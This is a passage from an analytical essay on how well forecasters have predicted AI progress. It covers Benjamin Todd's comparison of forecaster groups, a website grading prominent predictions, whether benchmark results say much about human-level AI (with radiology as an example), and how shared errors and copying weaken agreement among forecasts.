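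Respondents could also give a range that they thought 80% likely to contain the answer. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges contained it, but on revenue only 58% did. Respondents seem to have judged their uncertainty about test scores very well, but to have been overconfident about revenue.

### Todd's comparison of forecasters

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had slightly overestimated it. He suggested that people would have forecast well if they had read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months.

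Todd says his own forecasts also underestimated the speed of progress. In 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He gives two reasons for his errors. He didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also misread low scores, where a large improvement can look trivial. A rise from 2% to 4% slightly more than doubles the odds of solving a problem, so it is about as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

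Todd ranks superforecasters below experts, which fits the 2022 tournament well but LEAP only partly. LEAP's superforecasters expected faster progress on the time horizon than its experts did, and they were more accurate. Todd also writes that most people expected a horizon of three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI reached it in April. Three hours was the public's median forecast. The experts and superforecasters predicted 3.4 and 3.5 hours, and the model METR added in May fell just short of both. Correcting these small errors doesn't change his main finding.

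AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, had settled five by August 2026 and marked four as missed. Three of the misses came from company leaders. Dario Amodei had said that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one correct prediction was that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025.

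The website and Todd disagree less than they seem to. The website counts a forecast as missed if it comes true a month late, while Todd allows up to three times as long. The website also picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme. But Musk's prediction was more than slightly too fast, since it still hadn't come true in late 2026, nearly a year after its deadline.

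Todd's allowance also matters more for longer forecasts. Tripling the wait adds one year to a six-month forecast and 20 years to a ten-year forecast. Simon and Newell's chess forecast, which was off by a factor of about four, would nearly have passed. The leaders' record over 18 months therefore gives little reason to trust them on dates in the 2030s.

### What milestones reveal about human-level AI

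There is only poor evidence that people who are right about narrower AI milestones also tend to be right about when human-level AI will arrive. So even if forecasters keep underestimating AI on narrower tasks, their dates for human-level AI may not be too late.

In AI Digest's survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. The early group's accuracy scores averaged −0.014 and the late group's 0.059, with individual scores ranging from about −6 to 2. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions was also unrelated to their views on long-term risks, though those views were about catastrophe rather than dates.

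Epoch AI explains that someone can correctly predict a quick rise in benchmark scores and still expect HLMI late, because they think the scores measure little of what a job requires. This is a large part of the disagreement between Eli Lifland, who expects AGI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, who expects it later, so benchmark scores can't settle it.

How much benchmark results should change a forecast of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) depends on how much they indicate about AI's ability to do jobs. Suppose you think AI's abilities are equally likely to grow quickly or slowly, and the benchmark results were 2.5 times as likely if growth is quick. Your probability of quick growth should rise from 50% to 71%. If you think HLMI by 2050 is 80% likely with quick growth and 40% likely with slow growth, your probability of HLMI by 2050 rises from 60% to 69%. If you think benchmark results are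 weak evidence about jobs, so that the two figures are 65% and 55%, it rises only from 60% to 62%.

#### A solved benchmark and a finished job

By the end of 2025, AI could complete 72.6% of OSWorld's computer tasks. Computer science students had completed 72.4%, according to Binksmith and colleagues. This doesn't show that AI could replace an office worker, because the tasks take a person only about two minutes each and come with clear instructions. RE-Bench's AI research tasks are closer to real work, but they still give quick feedback and have few things going on at once, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code.

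The best-known case of the same mistake is in radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that computers would read scans better than any radiologist within five years and that the profession would disappear. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), a Townhall opinion piece, quotes his explanation that cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, so they still needed radiologists. He also said he had based his picture of the job on one former student, who read scans all day and never talked to anyone.

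Only the second reason bears on when machines will surpass people. The number of radiologists depends on demand, whereas HLMI is about what machines can do, whether or not anyone uses them. If scan-reading tests leave out much of a radiologist's work, a machine that passes them is still some way from doing the job. Hinton says that AI is now taking over the narrow task he had in mind, with about 100 approved systems. He expected this too soon and overestimated how much of the profession that task covered.

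In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the political commentator Richard Hanania accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have been right, but asks where the economic growth and job losses are. Most forecasters hadn't expected large effects on either by now, so the absence of those effects doesn't count against their forecasts. AI revenue counts somewhat against Hanania's view, because companies pay for AI that they find useful, and forecasters underestimated revenue by more than they underestimated most benchmark results.

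The milestone record makes earlier dates more likely, mostly for work that resembles the milestones. It is good evidence about mathematics and programming, where AI has beaten forecasts by years or decades, but very weak evidence about tasks such as wiring houses. Forecasters are also less reliable about more distant events. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. Nobody has measured whether any of this advantage remains over 30 years.

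### Whether forecasters copy one another

Forecasts that agree may not be independent, and then their agreement is worth less than it looks. Averaging works because different people's errors cancel, and errors that everyone shares don't. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of r, the average of N forecasts is only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

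If the errors of the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question in 2023 have a correlation of 0.3, their forecasts carry as much information as those of about three independent forecasters. Even with a correlation of 0.05, the equivalent is only about 20. Nobody knows the true correlation, but forecasters whose predictions for mathematics were nearly all too low clearly shared an error.

Forecasters can end up sharing errors by copying each other. They read each other's published dates, and few want to look foolish by straying far from the rest. AI Impacts' invitations included links to its earlier surveys, so respondents could look up what their colleagues had said. Panelists answering LEAP's question about AGI have a reason to consider each other's opinions, because a majority of the panel decides the outcome.

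Copying would also make forecasts change too slowly. Suppose the published date is 2060 and new evidence privately convinces everyone that 2040 is right. If each person answers with the midpoint of the latest published date and their own, the next three surveys will give 2050, 2045 and about 2042. The date keeps getting earlier even though there is no further evidence. The AI Impacts date for HLMI has moved rather like this since 2022, but it could also have done so if forecasters were working independently and saw new evidence of progress every year.

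Copying probably doesn't explain much of the survey results. Few respondents in 2023 had thought much about when HLMI would arrive, so most probably didn't know the earlier date well enough to copy it. Groups that were copying each other should also agree more than these do. The forecasts from Metaculus and LEAP's experts are about 25 years apart, even if their definitions explain part of that.

A more serious problem is that many forecasters use the same few measurements. METR's time horizons are the starting point for the AI Futures Project's model and for many personal forecasts, and METR's report on Anthropic led several people to move their dates earlier in November 2026. If METR has overestimated how fast AI is improving, all of those forecasts are too early for the same reason, even if the forecasters never read each other's work.
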